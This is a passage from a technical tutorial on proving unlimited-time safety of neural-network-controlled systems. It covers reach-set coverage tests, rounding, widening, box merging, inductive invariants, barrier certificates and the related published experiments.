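The simplest change is to replace $X_0$ with $[0, 2.05]$. The successors of this larger set fill $[1, 2.025]$, which lies inside it, so the test passes at $k = 1$. The proof holds for every starting state in the larger set, including those in $[0,1]$.

Enlarging the initial set helps only if its new upper end is at least 2 and less than 2.1. From $[0, 1.9]$, the upper bounds rise to 1.95, 1.975 and so on, and the containment test never passes, as before. From $[0, 2.2]$, the run ends at once because the initial set contains bad states.

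Enlarging the initial set doesn't guarantee termination, and the engineer has to guess which region to add. Simulations can help by showing where the system settles. In the cruise control example, the cars start 20 to 40 m apart and settle at 10 m, so the engineer could add states with distances near 10 m and small relative speeds. The initial set may consist of several separate pieces.

A larger initial set can also include states from which the system really fails. If the engineer adds states where the ego car is 20 m behind and closing at 8 m/s, the verifier will find a crash that no controller could prevent. That crash is irrelevant if the car never starts in those states or reaches them from its real starting states. An engineer who traces an overlap back to the added states should remove them and try again.

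### Rounding outward

A verifier can also round every bound outward to a multiple of some grid size. With a grid size of 0.1, the example gives

$$X_1 = [1, 1.5], \quad X_2 = [1.5, 1.8], \quad X_3 = [1.7, 1.9], \quad X_4 = [1.8, 2], \quad X_5 = [1.9, 2].$$

$X_5$ lies inside $X_4$, so the test passes at $k = 5$. Rounding helps because it replaces the upper bound's last, ever smaller increases with one jump to 2, where the bound stays.

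The result depends on the grid:

| Grid size | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | passes at $k = 3$ |
| 0.3 | false alarm at step 3 |
| 0.1 | passes at $k = 5$ |
| 0.01 | passes at $k = 8$ |

The grid size of 0.3 fails because 1.9 rounds up to 2.1. The coarser grid size of 0.5 succeeds because 2 happens to be a multiple of 0.5, so 1.9 rounds up only to 2.

#### Why rounding forces the run to end

If all the sets stay in a bounded region, rounding guarantees that the test eventually passes. Each bound can take only finitely many values in that region, so with a fixed template the verifier can compute only finitely many polyhedra.

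If the test fails at step $k$, at least one polyhedron in $X_k$ is new, because otherwise the earlier sets would contain all of $X_k$. So every failure uses up at least one of the $N$ polyhedra. The rounded initial set has already used one, so the test can fail at most $N - 1$ times and must pass by step $N$.

In the example, the 21 multiples of 0.1 from 0 to 2 form 231 intervals, counting single points. By this argument, the procedure must succeed by step 231, although 5 steps are enough.

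The reach sets have to stay in a bounded region. If each step adds 1 to $x$, the sets keep moving away even with rounding. The engineer can enforce a bound by treating every state outside a chosen region as bad. Every run then ends with either a proof or an overlap with the bad states. For the rotation without shrinking, the run must end with an overlap, because no finite union of polyhedra proves that system safe.

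#### What rounding costs

Cai and colleagues divide the state space into rectangular cells and round each reach set up to all the cells it touches. In one experiment, an aircraft steers along a taxiway using generated camera images, and the grid has 128 × 128 cells. The sets shrink towards the centre of the taxiway until they stop changing. The final set had 383 cells when the verifier rounded after every step, and 240 when it rounded after every second step.

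In their other experiment, a car brakes for a stopped vehicle. When the verifier rounded after every step, it couldn't prove a single cell safe, even at large distances and almost no speed. Each cell spans 60 cm of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed, and the controller acts 20 times per second. A car in the slowest row of cells therefore moves at most 1.5 cm per step, but if it crosses the edge of its cell, the verifier adds the whole next cell. The enclosure can then advance by 60 cm per step and reach the obstacle from almost 60 m away in about five seconds.

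Rounding after every second step proved 384 of the 10,000 cells safe, and rounding after every third step proved 2,669. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Cai and colleagues could not easily go beyond three steps, because each additional step makes the combined network larger.

With a grid, a shorter time step can leave more cells undecided, because the system moves less between roundings. Slowing the controller from 20 decisions per second to 5 cut the share of undecided cells from 38.7% to 3.5%, although the slower controller actually crashed from slightly more cells. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) also reports that reach sets blew up when the controller's fixed frequency increased.

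#### A margin instead of a grid

The small margin that protects a coverage test from numerical error can also make the test pass. Suppose the verifier extends each new interval by 0.01 at both ends before storing it, but applies the coverage test to the interval before extending it. The stored upper bounds in the example are then

$$1.51,\quad 1.765,\quad 1.893,\quad 1.956,\quad 1.988,\quad 2.004.$$

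The next upper bound is 2.002 before extension, so the test passes at $k = 7$. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* describes the same technique in a program that checks C code. The program enlarges each interval by a small fraction and tests for stability with the unenlarged result, so that its own rounding errors don't cause needless iterations.

A fixed margin, here 0.01, also guarantees termination if the reach sets stay in a bounded region. Whenever the containment test fails, we can pick a state $p$ in the new set that lies outside all the stored sets. Each stored set extends at least 0.01 beyond the states picked from it earlier, so $p$ is more than 0.01 away from every state picked before. A bounded region can hold only finitely many points this far apart, so the test can fail only finitely many times.

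The margin doesn't tie the sets to a grid, so a slow car no longer jumps 60 cm per step. But a margin can also build up over many steps, and a very small margin may allow so many failures that the guarantee has little practical value.

### Widening and narrowing

Rounding makes a set slightly larger than necessary. Widening makes much larger jumps and bases them on how the set has been growing.

The verifier keeps a single growing set $W$, starting with $W_0 = X_0$. In each round it computes $\text{post}(W_n)$. If this lies inside $W_n$, then $W_n$ is an inductive invariant and the verifier only has to compare it with $B$. Otherwise it computes

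$$W_{n+1} = W_n \mathbin{\nabla} \text{post}(W_n).$$

The operator $\nabla$ is a *widening* if its result always contains both inputs and every sequence built by applying it repeatedly stops growing after finitely many rounds.

The standard widening for intervals keeps each bound that hasn't moved outward and sends every other bound to infinity. In the example, $\text{post}([0,1]) = [1, 1.5]$. The lower bound 0 stays, but the upper bound has risen from 1 to 1.5, so $W_1 = [0, \infty)$. The successors of $W_1$ fill $[1, \infty)$, which lies inside $W_1$, so the verifier has found an invariant after one widening. However, this invariant includes the bad states.

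The same rule works for any template polyhedron. Each bound can go to infinity only once, so with $n$ directions the set can grow at most $n$ times. Unlike rounding, widening guarantees termination even when the reach sets are unbounded. If each step adds 1 to $x$ and the bad states are those with $x \le -1$, widening finds the invariant $x \ge 0$ at once. It might also make octagons work for cruise control by sending the bounds on absolute position to infinity. The distance between the cars would have to settle first, or widening would remove the bound on distance too.

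#### Recovering lost precision

*Narrowing* tries to shrink an invariant $W$ that widening has made too large. The verifier computes $\text{post}(W)$ once more and takes the smallest template polyhedron $V$ that contains both $X_0$ and $\text{post}(W)$. $V$ is no larger than $W$, and it is still an invariant because

$$F(V) \subseteq F(W) \subseteq \text{post}(W) \subseteq V.$$

The verifier can repeat this step as often as is useful and stop after any round. A narrowing operator restricts which bounds may shrink, for example to infinite ones only, so the repetition ends by itself.

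In the example, narrowing still gives $V = [0, \infty)$, because the successors of $[0,\infty)$ also have no upper bound. If a mechanical stop kept $x$ from exceeding 2.05, the successors of $[0,\infty)$ would fill $[1, 2.05]$ and narrowing would give $[0, 2.05]$, which avoids the bad set. Narrowing can recover a bound only if the system's equations impose one on the successors of the enlarged set.

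#### Stopping at thresholds

A better widening tries some finite values before infinity. The engineer chooses a finite list of thresholds $T$ that includes $-\infty$ and $\infty$. When an upper bound $b$ rises to $b'$, the verifier replaces it with

$$\min\{h \in T : h \ge b'\},$$

and it treats lower bounds in the same way. With 2.05 in the list, the rise from 1 to 1.5 gives $W_1 = [0, 2.05]$. Its successors fill $[1, 2.025]$, so the verifier has its proof. The invariant is the same as with the enlarged initial set, but the engineer supplied only a number to try.

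This still terminates, because each bound can move through the list only once. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* shows why the thresholds don't have to be exact. For a variable that starts at $x_0$ and changes by $x \mapsto \alpha x + \beta$ with $0 \le \alpha < 1$, the range from $-M$ to $M$ is an invariant for every

$$M \ge \max\left\{|x_0|,\ \frac{|\beta|}{1-\alpha}\right\}.$$

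In the example, the right-hand side is 2, so any threshold of at least 2 stops the growth, and those below 2.1 also avoid the bad set. If several assignments of this form can occur, $M$ only has to satisfy the condition for each of them.

The analyser uses thresholds that grow by a constant factor. With thresholds 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., the example succeeds at 2. With 1, 10, 100, ..., the result is $[0, 10]$, which overlaps the bad set. According to the paper, the factor hardly mattered at first, but a smaller one was needed to remove some false alarms once the rest of the analysis had become more precise.

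#### Widening too early

With several variables, thresholds can fail because two bounds push each other upwards. Let each step send $(x, y)$ to $(y + 1,\ 0.5x)$, starting from $[0,1]^2$, with thresholds at powers of ten. At the first step $x$ can reach 2, so its bound goes to 10. Then $y$ can reach 5, and its bound also goes to 10. Now $x$ can reach 11, so its bound goes to 100, which lets $y$ reach 50, and so on until both bounds are infinite.

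Waiting one round before widening is enough here. The smallest rectangle containing the initial set and its successors is $[0,2] \times [0,1]$. The successors of this rectangle fill $[1,2] \times [0,1]$, which lies inside it, so widening is unnecessary. The analyser for C code therefore runs a number of ordinary rounds before it starts widening. It also skips widening in a round where a variable has just become stable, but only a limited number of times.

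Widening a single polyhedron is imprecise for a learned controller, because the polyhedron must enclose the successors under every action at once. A verifier could instead keep and widen one polyhedron per action. It would still have only finitely many bounds to move, so the run would end.

### Splitting and merging

Splitting a set tightens the verifier's enclosures and can remove false alarms, but it produces more sets. Merging does the opposite. Neither guarantees termination. In the example $x \mapsto 0.5x + 1$, splitting doesn't change the exact sets, and each step has only one set, so there is nothing to merge.

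Clavière and colleagues had to split the set of initial states before they could start the analysis. In their collision avoidance problem, the other aircraft first appears somewhere on a circle with a radius of 8,000 feet around the drone. Any single box that covers the circle also contains its centre, where the aircraft collide, so they divided the circle into 629 arcs and the possible headings at each arc into 316 ranges. This gave 198,764 initial boxes.

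When the verifier could not prove a box safe, it halved the box along three dimensions and tried the eight smaller boxes, with up to two successive splits. In about 12 days of computation, it proved the system safe for 90.3% of the initial states. The success rate was about 75% when the other aircraft approached from the front left or front right, and between 85% and 100% when it approached from other directions.

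An analysis that covers a fixed period can treat each initial box as a separate problem, but a proof for unlimited time may need all the boxes together. In the earlier example of the rotating, shrinking square, the four quarters covered each other's successors. If the verifier analyzed one quarter alone, its rectangles would keep growing until they reached the bad set.

#### Merging with a cap

The drone's controller has five possible commands. If the verifier can't rule out any of them, each box leads to five boxes after one second and to $5^{20}$, about 95 trillion, after 20 seconds. Clavière and colleagues therefore set a cap $\Gamma$ on the number of boxes per step. At each step, the verifier does the following:

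1. Count the boxes. If there are no more than $\Gamma$, go on to compute their successors.
2. Otherwise, group the boxes by command.
3. Within each group, compute the distance between the centres of every two boxes.
4. Take the closest pair from all the groups, replace it with the smallest box that contains both, and return to the first instruction.

The algorithm never merges boxes with different commands, because the current command affects how the drone turns and which network runs next. The cap $\Gamma$ must therefore be at least the number of commands, and the experiment used the minimum, 5. With this cap, the work grows only linearly with the number of steps.

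For example, suppose three boxes with the same command are the intervals $[0,1]$, $[1.5,2]$ and $[5,6]$, and the cap is 2. The first two have the closest centres, so the algorithm merges them into $[0,2]$, which adds the gap between 1 and 1.5. Merging the boxes with the closest centres doesn't always add the least. Among $[0,10]$, $[9,10]$ and $[12,13]$, the last two have the closest centres, and merging them adds the gap between 10 and 12. Merging the first two would have added nothing, since $[0,10]$ already contains $[9,10]$.

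A verifier that uses a coverage test should drop covered pieces before it merges the rest, because two pieces may each lie inside the earlier sets even when the smallest box around both doesn't. If a merged set overlaps $B$, the verifier can undo the merge, as ReachECO does.

### What absorbing states cost in the probabilistic experiments

Bacci's experiments on controllers that choose actions at random show how much precision this kind of shortcut can lose. The network gives each action a probability that depends on the state. The verifier computes an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state within a fixed number of steps: 20 for the bouncing ball, 7 for cruise control, and 6 for a pendulum that the controller must keep upright.

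To find this bound, the program builds a graph of polyhedra connected by possible steps. It splits a polyhedron until each action's probability varies by at most a limit $\varphi$ within each piece. The program can absorb a new polyhedron into a larger one already in the graph instead of computing its successors. The table gives results from *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first without and then with absorption. The bouncing ball starts from the larger of two regions.

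| Plant and shape | $\varphi$ | Polyhedra | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, rectangles | 0.1 | 18,890 → 1,727 | 0.006 → 0.63 | 91 → 30 |
| Ball, octagons | 0.1 | 13,437 → 2,489 | 0 → 0 | 111 → 33 |
| Cruise control, rectangles | 0.33 | 11,334 → 1,522 | 0.040 → 0.084 | 176 → 85 |
| Cruise control, octagons | 0.33 | 7,609 → 1,415 | 0.031 → 0.078 | 152 → 60 |
| Cruise control, custom | 0.33 | 6,710 → 2,440 | 0.038 → 0.47 | 113 → 70 |
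| Cruise control, rectangles | 0.5 | 3,981 → 593 | 0.17 → 0.62 | 64 → 29 |
| Cruise control, octagons | 0.5 | 2,662 → 801 | 0.12 → 0.12 | 52 → 30 |
| Cruise control, custom | 0.5 | 2,809 → 1,102 | 0.16 → 0.53 | 48 → 34 |
| Pendulum, rectangles | 0.5 | 5,436 → 1,494 | 0.057 → 0.057 | 69 → 71 |

All of these are valid upper bounds, so the lowest is the most informative. The octagons prove that the ball can't fail within 20 steps, so the bounds of 0.63 (with rectangles) and 0.006 come entirely from over-approximation.

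Absorbing a new polyhedron into a larger one raises the bound when the larger one touches the bad set. Suppose one polyhedron in the graph contains all distances from 0 to 50 m and so includes a crash. A new polyhedron with distances of 40 to 41 m may be harmless, but once the program absorbs it, every path to the new polyhedron counts as a path to a possible crash. Bacci compares such large polyhedra to sinks. The program splits a polyhedron only where the action probabilities vary, so it doesn't split a large one that includes a crash if the probabilities are uniform across it.

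This also explains why the custom template did poorly in cruise control. Its directions follow the network's decision boundary, so the program needed only 25 pieces in one region of the state space, compared with 334 octagons or 450 rectangles. But with fewer pieces, each one is larger and absorbs more of its neighbours.

For the pendulum, the polyhedra were small enough that absorption didn't change the bound. According to the paper's text, absorption reduced the running time in this case, but its table lists 71 minutes with absorption and 69 without.

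Merging separate polyhedra into a new, larger one is risky in a proof for unlimited time, because a single overlap between the merged set and $B$ stops the whole run. Dropping covered polyhedra avoids this risk.

#### Why random choices rarely allow an invariant

These experiments use a fixed number of steps because, as Bacci points out, an invariant is very unlikely to exist. The network gives every action a positive probability in every state. An invariant has to contain every possible successor, however improbable, so it must allow for a car that accelerates at every step.

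Over unlimited time, even very improbable failures can become almost certain. Suppose the controller in the earlier system, which either halves $x$ or adds 0.4, now chooses at random and halves $x$ with a probability of at least 1% in every state. The bad states are still $x \le 0.5$ and $x \ge 2.5$. Three halvings in a row take any safe state to a bad one, and this happens with a probability of at least $0.01^3 = 10^{-6}$. The probability of staying safe for $3m$ steps is therefore at most $(1 - 10^{-6})^m$, which tends to zero as $m$ grows.

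An engineer can make the controller deterministic by having the trained network always take its most probable action. The coverage test then has a realistic chance of passing.

### The order of exploration

The waiting-list version of the procedure can take polyhedra from the list in any order. The result is sound whatever the order, but the order can determine whether the procedure terminates.

Let each step again send $x$ to $0.5x + 1$, and let the initial set consist of two intervals, $[0,1]$ and $[1, 2.05]$. If the verifier always takes the newest interval first, it might start with $[0,1]$, continue with $[1, 1.5]$ and $[1.5, 1.75]$, and follow this branch forever without processing $[1, 2.05]$. If it takes the oldest interval first, it processes $[0,1]$ and $[1,2.05]$ before their successors, $[1,1.5]$ and $[1.5, 2.025]$. Both successors lie inside $[1, 2.05]$, so the run ends with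 a proof.

The order in which a verifier explores sets affects how much work it does, even if every run is certain to end. Herbreteau and Tran (2015), in *Improving search order for reachability testing in timed automata*, study machines with finitely many modes and several clocks. Their verifier drops a set if it lies inside a single visited set. If the verifier explores a small set and later reaches a larger one that contains it, the work on the small set was wasted. They construct a chain of $n$ such situations in which the wrong order can produce about $2^n$ sets.

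Exploring the oldest set first is often much faster in their field than exploring the newest first, because sets reached in fewer steps tend to be larger. This isn't always enough, since a small set's descendants may already be on the waiting list when a larger set containing it appears. Deleting all of these descendants would be wasteful, because the larger set often leads to some of the same sets, which the verifier would then have to explore again.

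Herbreteau and Tran instead give the large set priority over the small set's waiting descendants. The verifier then reaches the large set's descendants first, which makes most of the small set's descendants unnecessary. Together with a second rule that delays some sets, this gave the best possible order on all but one of their standard benchmarks. The idea doesn't depend on clocks, so it should also work for learned controllers, but these benchmarks don't show how much time it would save there.

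### Testing coverage only every few steps

Checking containment in a union can take longer than computing the next set, so a verifier may run the test only every fifth step, for example. This is sound because a test that passes at any step is a proof. If the reach sets are exact, the verifier computes at most four extra steps, since a test that passes once also passes at every later step. If the enclosures aren't monotone, the test may pass at step 7 and fail at step 10, and the verifier would miss the proof.

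Skipping containment tests also lets polyhedra that are already covered produce successors. If each polyhedron leads to two actions, five steps without a test can turn one polyhedron into 32. A sensible compromise is to check at every step whether each new polyhedron lies inside a single earlier one, and to test against the union of earlier ones less often.

Cai and colleagues test every $m$ steps for another reason, which is that their verifier works in blocks of $m$ steps. It computes the sets at steps $k+1$ to $k+m$ directly from the set at step $k$, rounds them all to cells, and continues from the last one. It stops when the sets at steps $k$ and $k+m$ are equal. If the reach sets alternate from one block to the next, this would never happen, even on a finite grid, so the verifier also needs a step limit. A test against the union of the earlier sets would stop in that case.

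### What to try first

The experiments use different systems and don't compare these measures directly. The following order is therefore a judgement based on how the measures work:

1. Check that the template doesn't bound a quantity that grows forever. Rounding, margins and merging can't make up for that.
2. Take the oldest polyhedron first and drop covered ones. This adds no states to the sets.
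3. If the run continues and each new set extends only slightly past the earlier ones, store the sets with a small margin. If that isn't enough, round outward, with a grid size well below the distance the system moves in one step.
4. If the sets approach a region that simulations have already revealed, add that region to the initial set or use its edges as thresholds for widening.
5. If there are too many polyhedra, merge those that are close together and come from the same action. If the run ends in an overlap instead, undo recent merges and then split the set that led to it.
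6. Send a bound to infinity only if safety seems not to depend on it. Narrowing may not bring it back.

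## What other ways are there to prove safety for unlimited time?

The coverage test assembles its invariant from reach sets, so the engineer doesn't know in advance what the invariant will look like. An engineer can also propose a set $I$ first and then check it. The set proves the system safe for unlimited time if it meets three conditions:

$$X_0 \subseteq I, \qquad F(I) \subseteq I, \qquad I \cap B = \emptyset.$$

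In other words, $I$ must be an inductive invariant that contains no bad state. Checking this requires computing only one step of the system, however long the system takes to settle. In the earlier example where each step sends $x$ to $0.5x + 1$, the exact reach sets never pass the coverage test, but proposing $[0, 2.05]$ gives a proof.

The hard part is finding the set. Taking all states that aren't bad usually fails, because some of them lead to bad states. In cruise control, for example, a state in which ego is 10 cm behind the lead car and closing at 8 m/s isn't bad, but its successor is. A better set is given by the earlier braking-distance condition, $2d \ge v^2$, where $d$ is the distance and $v$ the closing speed. The learned controller then has to brake at the edge of this set, even in states that it never visits in practice. If it accelerates in one of them, the check fails even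 though the system may be safe.

### Splitting the check between controller and plant

Even a single step can be hard to check. General-purpose solvers for logical formulas with arithmetic, called SMT solvers, struggle with large networks, and many neural network verifiers can't handle the plant. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, therefore divide the check in two. They introduce a *bridge* $G$, a set of pairs of a state $s$ and a controller output $a$, with these conditions:

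$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{Controller:} && (s, \sigma(s)) \in G \text{ for every } s \in I, \\
&\text{Plant:} && \text{for every } (s,a) \in G, \text{ every successor of } s \text{ under } a \text{ is in } I.
\end{aligned}
$$

Together, the controller condition and the plant condition imply that no step leaves $I$. A neural network verifier can check the controller condition without a model of the plant, and an SMT solver can check the plant condition without the network.

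The bridge has to record which output belongs to which state. Zhou and Tripakis show this with a counter that should cycle through 0, 1, 2 and 3. The network outputs −1 at 0, 1 and 2, which makes the plant add 1, and it outputs 1 at 3, which resets the counter. A bridge that lists only the possible outputs, −1 and 1, would allow −1 at 3, which would take the counter to 4. A bridge that pairs −1 with states 0 to 2 and 1 with state 3 completes the proof.

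Their program builds the bridge automatically when $I$ is a union of boxes:

1. Take a box from the list, which initially contains the boxes of $I$.
2. Use bound propagation to enclose the network's outputs on that box.
3. If every state in the box, combined with every output in the enclosure, leads back into $I$, add these pairs to the bridge.
4. If every such combination leads out of $I$, stop, because $I$ isn't an invariant.
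5. Otherwise cut the box in half along every dimension and put the pieces on the list.

The proof is complete when the list is empty, but the program may keep cutting boxes forever. Suppose the controller in the limit example outputs $a = 1 - 0.5x$ and the plant adds $a$ to $x$. The interval $[0,2]$ is an invariant, but the program can't prove it. On a piece $[2-\varepsilon, 2]$, however small, the output ranges from 0 to $\varepsilon/2$, so the program has to allow for $x = 2$ together with $a = \varepsilon/2$, which leads out of the interval. With $[0, 2.05]$, the program succeeds after six cuts, because the successors stay at least 0.025 below the upper end, which leaves room for this overestimate. An engineer should therefore propose a set that the system enters with some margin.

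#### The maze experiments

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on an object that a network steers through a plane. Each step adds 0.1 times the network's two outputs to the object's coordinates. The object must stay in a rectangle with $x$ between 0.22 and 0.98 and $y$ between 0.54 and 0.98, and they proposed a slightly smaller rectangle as the invariant. The networks had two layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons each. For comparison, they gave the whole one-step check to the SMT solver Z3:

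| Neurons per layer | Undivided check | Divided check |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s |
| 48 | 410 s | 0.5 s |
| 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s |
| 64 | over an hour | 0.8 s |
| 128 | over an hour | 2.2 s, proposal disproved |
| 1,024 | over an hour | 1.9 s |

In a variant, the plant could carry out anywhere from half to all of each movement. With retrained networks, the divided check proved the proposed set invariant for all nine network sizes, in at most 5.2 seconds. The undivided check timed out on networks with 56 or more neurons per layer.

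The disproof for the network with 128 neurons per layer applies only to the proposed rectangle. Some state inside that rectangle leads outside it, but the object may never reach that state. Even if it does, it could go slightly outside the proposed rectangle and still be within the larger safe one.

These experiments show that a large network needn't be an obstacle. They are weaker evidence about large plants, because the maze has only two state variables. Cutting a box in half along every dimension produces 4 pieces with two state variables, but 4,096 for a quadrotor with 12. NNV, a bounded-time tool, analysed 50 steps with the largest network in a few seconds, so the main gain is the unlimited-time guarantee rather than speed.

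Zhou and Tripakis expected that network verifiers might eventually handle the plant as well. In the 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues, one verifier bounds the controller and the plant together, which is a step toward this.

### Checking only the boundary

In continuous time, a trajectory can leave a box only by crossing one of its faces. So the box is invariant if the system's velocity never points outward on any face, and the interior doesn't need to be checked.

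*Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* uses this fact by constructing an *embedding system*, whose state is the list of a box's lower and upper bounds. It uses bound propagation to set each bound's speed, accounting for the worst case on that bound's face. If no lower bound is falling and no upper bound is rising, the box is invariant.

For example, let $x$ change at the rate $-x + w$, with a disturbance $w$ between −0.5 and 0.5. For an interval $[l, u]$, the worst cases at the two ends give the embedding system

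$$\dot l = -l - 0.5, \qquad \dot u = -u + 0.5.$$

At $[-2, 2]$, the lower end rises at a rate of 1.5 and the upper end falls at the same rate, so the interval is invariant. Running the embedding system forward from there gives the intervals

$$[-0.5 - 1.5e^{-t},\ 0.5 + 1.5e^{-t}],$$

which shrink towards $[-0.5, 0.5]$. Every interval along the way is also invariant, and the trajectories that start in $[-2,2]$ all converge to the smallest one. Running the embedding system backwards gives larger invariant sets for as long as the condition on the bounds holds. To guarantee this nesting, the bounds on the velocity have to be monotone, which the coverage test doesn't require.

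The paper applies the method to two vehicles with eight state variables in total. A network with two layers of 100 neurons steers the leader, and a simple formula makes the other follow. The program used sets that are boxes in transformed coordinates but slanted in the original ones. It verified the first set in 0.38 seconds and computed a family of 93 nested sets in 40 seconds.

These sets surround the point where the vehicles come to rest. The first one keeps the leader within 0.06 units of that point in each coordinate. The leader's training task included obstacles with a radius of 2.25, centred at $(\pm 4, \pm 4)$, so the proof doesn't cover the drive past them. A bounded-time verifier could cover that drive. If it proves that every trajectory avoids $B$ until time $T$ and is then inside an invariant set that avoids $B$, the system is safe for unlimited time.

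### Training the controller to fit the invariant

For many machines, no box can be invariant in the original coordinates. For example, suppose an object has position $p$ and velocity $v$, and a controller sets its acceleration. The box where $p$ and $v$ both lie between −1 and 1 includes the state $p = 1$, $v = 1$. From that state, the object leaves the box whatever the controller does.

Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, remove such corners with additional faces. In their example, the controller sets the acceleration to $-2p - 3v$, and the new faces require $p + v$ to lie between −1 and 1 too. The velocity then never points outward:

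| Face | States on the face | Rate of change across the face |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | $v$ from −1 to 0 | $v$, at most 0 |
| $v = 1$ | $p$ from −1 to 0 | $-2p - 3$, at most −1 |
| $p + v = 1$ | $p$ from 0 to 1 | $-2(p+v) = -2$ |

The opposite faces behave in the same way by symmetry.

To automate this, Harapanahalli and Coogan treat $q = p + v$ as a third coordinate, which turns the polytope into part of a three-dimensional box. An ordinary box check would fail because the box's face $p = 1$ includes points where $v = 1$. But the real system always satisfies $q = p + v$, so $p = 1$ and $q \le 1$ imply $v \le 0$. The program uses such relations to trim each face before bounding the velocity. For the face $p + v = 1$, it computes a bound of −4/3, which is looser than the exact value of −2 but still negative.

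All the lower and upper bounds together form a single point in the state space of the embedding system. One evaluation at this point therefore decides whether the program can certify the polytope. Let $\underline{e}_i$ and $\overline{e}_i$ be the computed rates of change of the $i$th lower and upper bounds. The condition is

$$\underline{e}_i \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \overline{e}_i \le 0 \quad\text{for every } i.$$

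This is cheap enough to check throughout training. The training program adds the penalty

$$\sum_i \max(\overline{e}_i + \varepsilon,\, 0) + \sum_i \max(-\underline{e}_i + \varepsilon,\, 0)$$

to the network's usual objective, where $\varepsilon$ is a small safety margin. The penalty is positive whenever a face violates the condition or comes too close to violating it, so training adjusts the weights until the polytope passes. A failed check during training is only a reason to continue.

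#### How large are the sets, and how large can the system be?

Harapanahalli and Coogan trained a controller for a segway with three state variables, allowing for errors of 2% in each of 11 physical parameters. The whole process took 150 seconds, compared with 2,758 seconds for FI-ODE, an earlier method that samples the boundary of the proposed set. However, FI-ODE's invariant had about a hundred times the volume, so its guarantee covers far more starting states.

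They also trained one network to control every vehicle in a platoon. Setup and training took 43 seconds for 4 vehicles (8 state variables) and about 25 minutes for 28 vehicles (56 state variables). No grid could cover 56 dimensions, but the number of faces grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles. The task was easier than real driving in one respect, since the training objective was only the penalty and the network just had to keep the vehicles inside the polytope.

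### Searching a finite graph

An engineer who has no set to propose can divide the state space into finitely many cells. The verifier draws an arrow from one cell to another if a step might lead there, then follows the arrows from the initial cells. As with rounding to a grid, the search must end because the number of cells is finite. If it reaches no cell that overlaps $B$, the visited cells form an invariant. Searching backwards from the cells that overlap $B$ instead shows which starting cells are safe.

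#### Continuous control of a taxiing aircraft

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* applies this idea to the camera-guided taxiing aircraft that Cai and colleagues also studied. The grid again has $128 \times 128$ cells and covers the distance from the centre line and the heading. For each cell, the program simulates trajectories to estimate the region the aircraft passes through in one analysis step. It then fits a linear function to the network's outputs in that region and adds an error margin. A reachability tool for continuous motion can analyse this simpler controller. If the computed sets leave the region, the program enlarges the region and repeats the calculation.

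The table shows the share of cells from which the analysis found that the aircraft stays on the runway:

| Control updates | 1 per second | 2 per second | 10 per second | 100 per second | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells found safe | 90% | 89% | 76% | 0% | 84% |

More frequent control made the analysis harder, as it did for the braking car of Cai and colleagues, because the system moves less between roundings. Continuous control avoids this problem, probably because analysis steps no longer have to match the control period in length. In a forward search from positions up to 9 m from the centre line, the reach set shrank to a small area under continuous control but grew at the higher fixed frequencies.

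The 84% isn't yet proven, because the error margins came from sampled outputs. The authors used two network verifiers to check whether the margins covered every output. For around 80% of the cells, the verifiers reached no answer, in many cases after 12 hours. They confirmed most of the others but found a few outputs that exceeded the margins by about 5%. Enlarging all the margins by 10% lowered the share of safe cells only to 83%, but most of the margins remained unconfirmed.

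#### Predicates instead of cells

*Predicate abstraction* replaces the grid with a list of predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the state. States that give every predicate the same truth value form one abstract state. In the earlier plane example, each step sends $(x,y)$ to $(2y,\ 0.3x)$, starting from $[-1,1]^2$, and a state is bad if $|x| \ge 3$. With the single predicate $|x| < 3$, the verifier raises a false alarm, because the unreachable state $(0,2)$ satisfies the predicate and leads to $(4,0)$.

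Under the law of motion, the next $x$ is $2y$, so $|x| < 3$ will hold after one step exactly when $|y| < 1.5$ holds now. This suggests adding $|y| < 1.5$ as a predicate. If both predicates hold now, then after one step $|x|$ is still below 3 and $|y|$ is below 0.9. The system therefore stays in one abstract state, whereas a grid might need hundreds of cells.

Planning researchers call a controller that chooses from a list of actions an action policy. To verify one, the verifier has to calculate, for each possible arrow, whether some state with the first set of answers makes the network choose an action that leads to a state with the second. A list of $n$ predicates can produce up to $2^n$ abstract states, about a million for 20 predicates, although the search may reach only a few. After a false alarm, the verifier can add predicates and search again, but it may have to repeat this forever,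 even though each search ends.

### Two more proof methods

#### k-induction

The one-step check fails when a safe-looking state leads to a bad one, even if the system could never have arrived at the safe-looking state. *k-induction* excludes many such states by considering longer histories. Write $x_0 \to x_1$ if $x_1$ is a possible successor of $x_0$. The method has two conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
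&\text{Start:} && x_0 \in X_0,\; x_0 \to \dots \to x_{k-1} \;\Rightarrow\; x_0, \dots, x_{k-1} \notin B, \\
&\text{Step:} && x_0 \to \dots \to x_k,\; x_0, \dots, x_{k-1} \notin B \;\Rightarrow\; x_k \notin B.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first $k$ states of every real trajectory are safe, and $k$ safe states in a row always lead to another safe state. By induction, the system is safe for unlimited time. With $k = 1$, this is the one-step check for the set of all states outside $B$.

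In the plane example, the proof fails with $k = 1$ because of the state $(0,2)$. With $k = 2$, the $x$-coordinate after two steps is $0.6x_0$, where $x_0$ is the original $x$-coordinate. Since $|x_0| < 3$, we have $|0.6x_0| < 1.8$, and the proof succeeds without any predicate about $y$.

Cruise control is less suitable. If the model puts no limit on speed, a car closing at 100 m/s from 4,900 m away can brake for over 85 seconds and still crash, and at higher speeds a car can stay safe even longer before crashing. No $k$ works unless the engineer also limits the speeds. Each increase in $k$ also adds another copy of the network to the formula.

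#### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* describes the invariant with a function $\beta$ that separates reachable states from bad ones. In discrete time, it is enough that

$$\beta \le 0 \text{ on } X_0, \qquad \beta > 0 \text{ on } B, \qquad \beta(x^+) \le \beta(x) \text{ for every step } x \to x^+.$$

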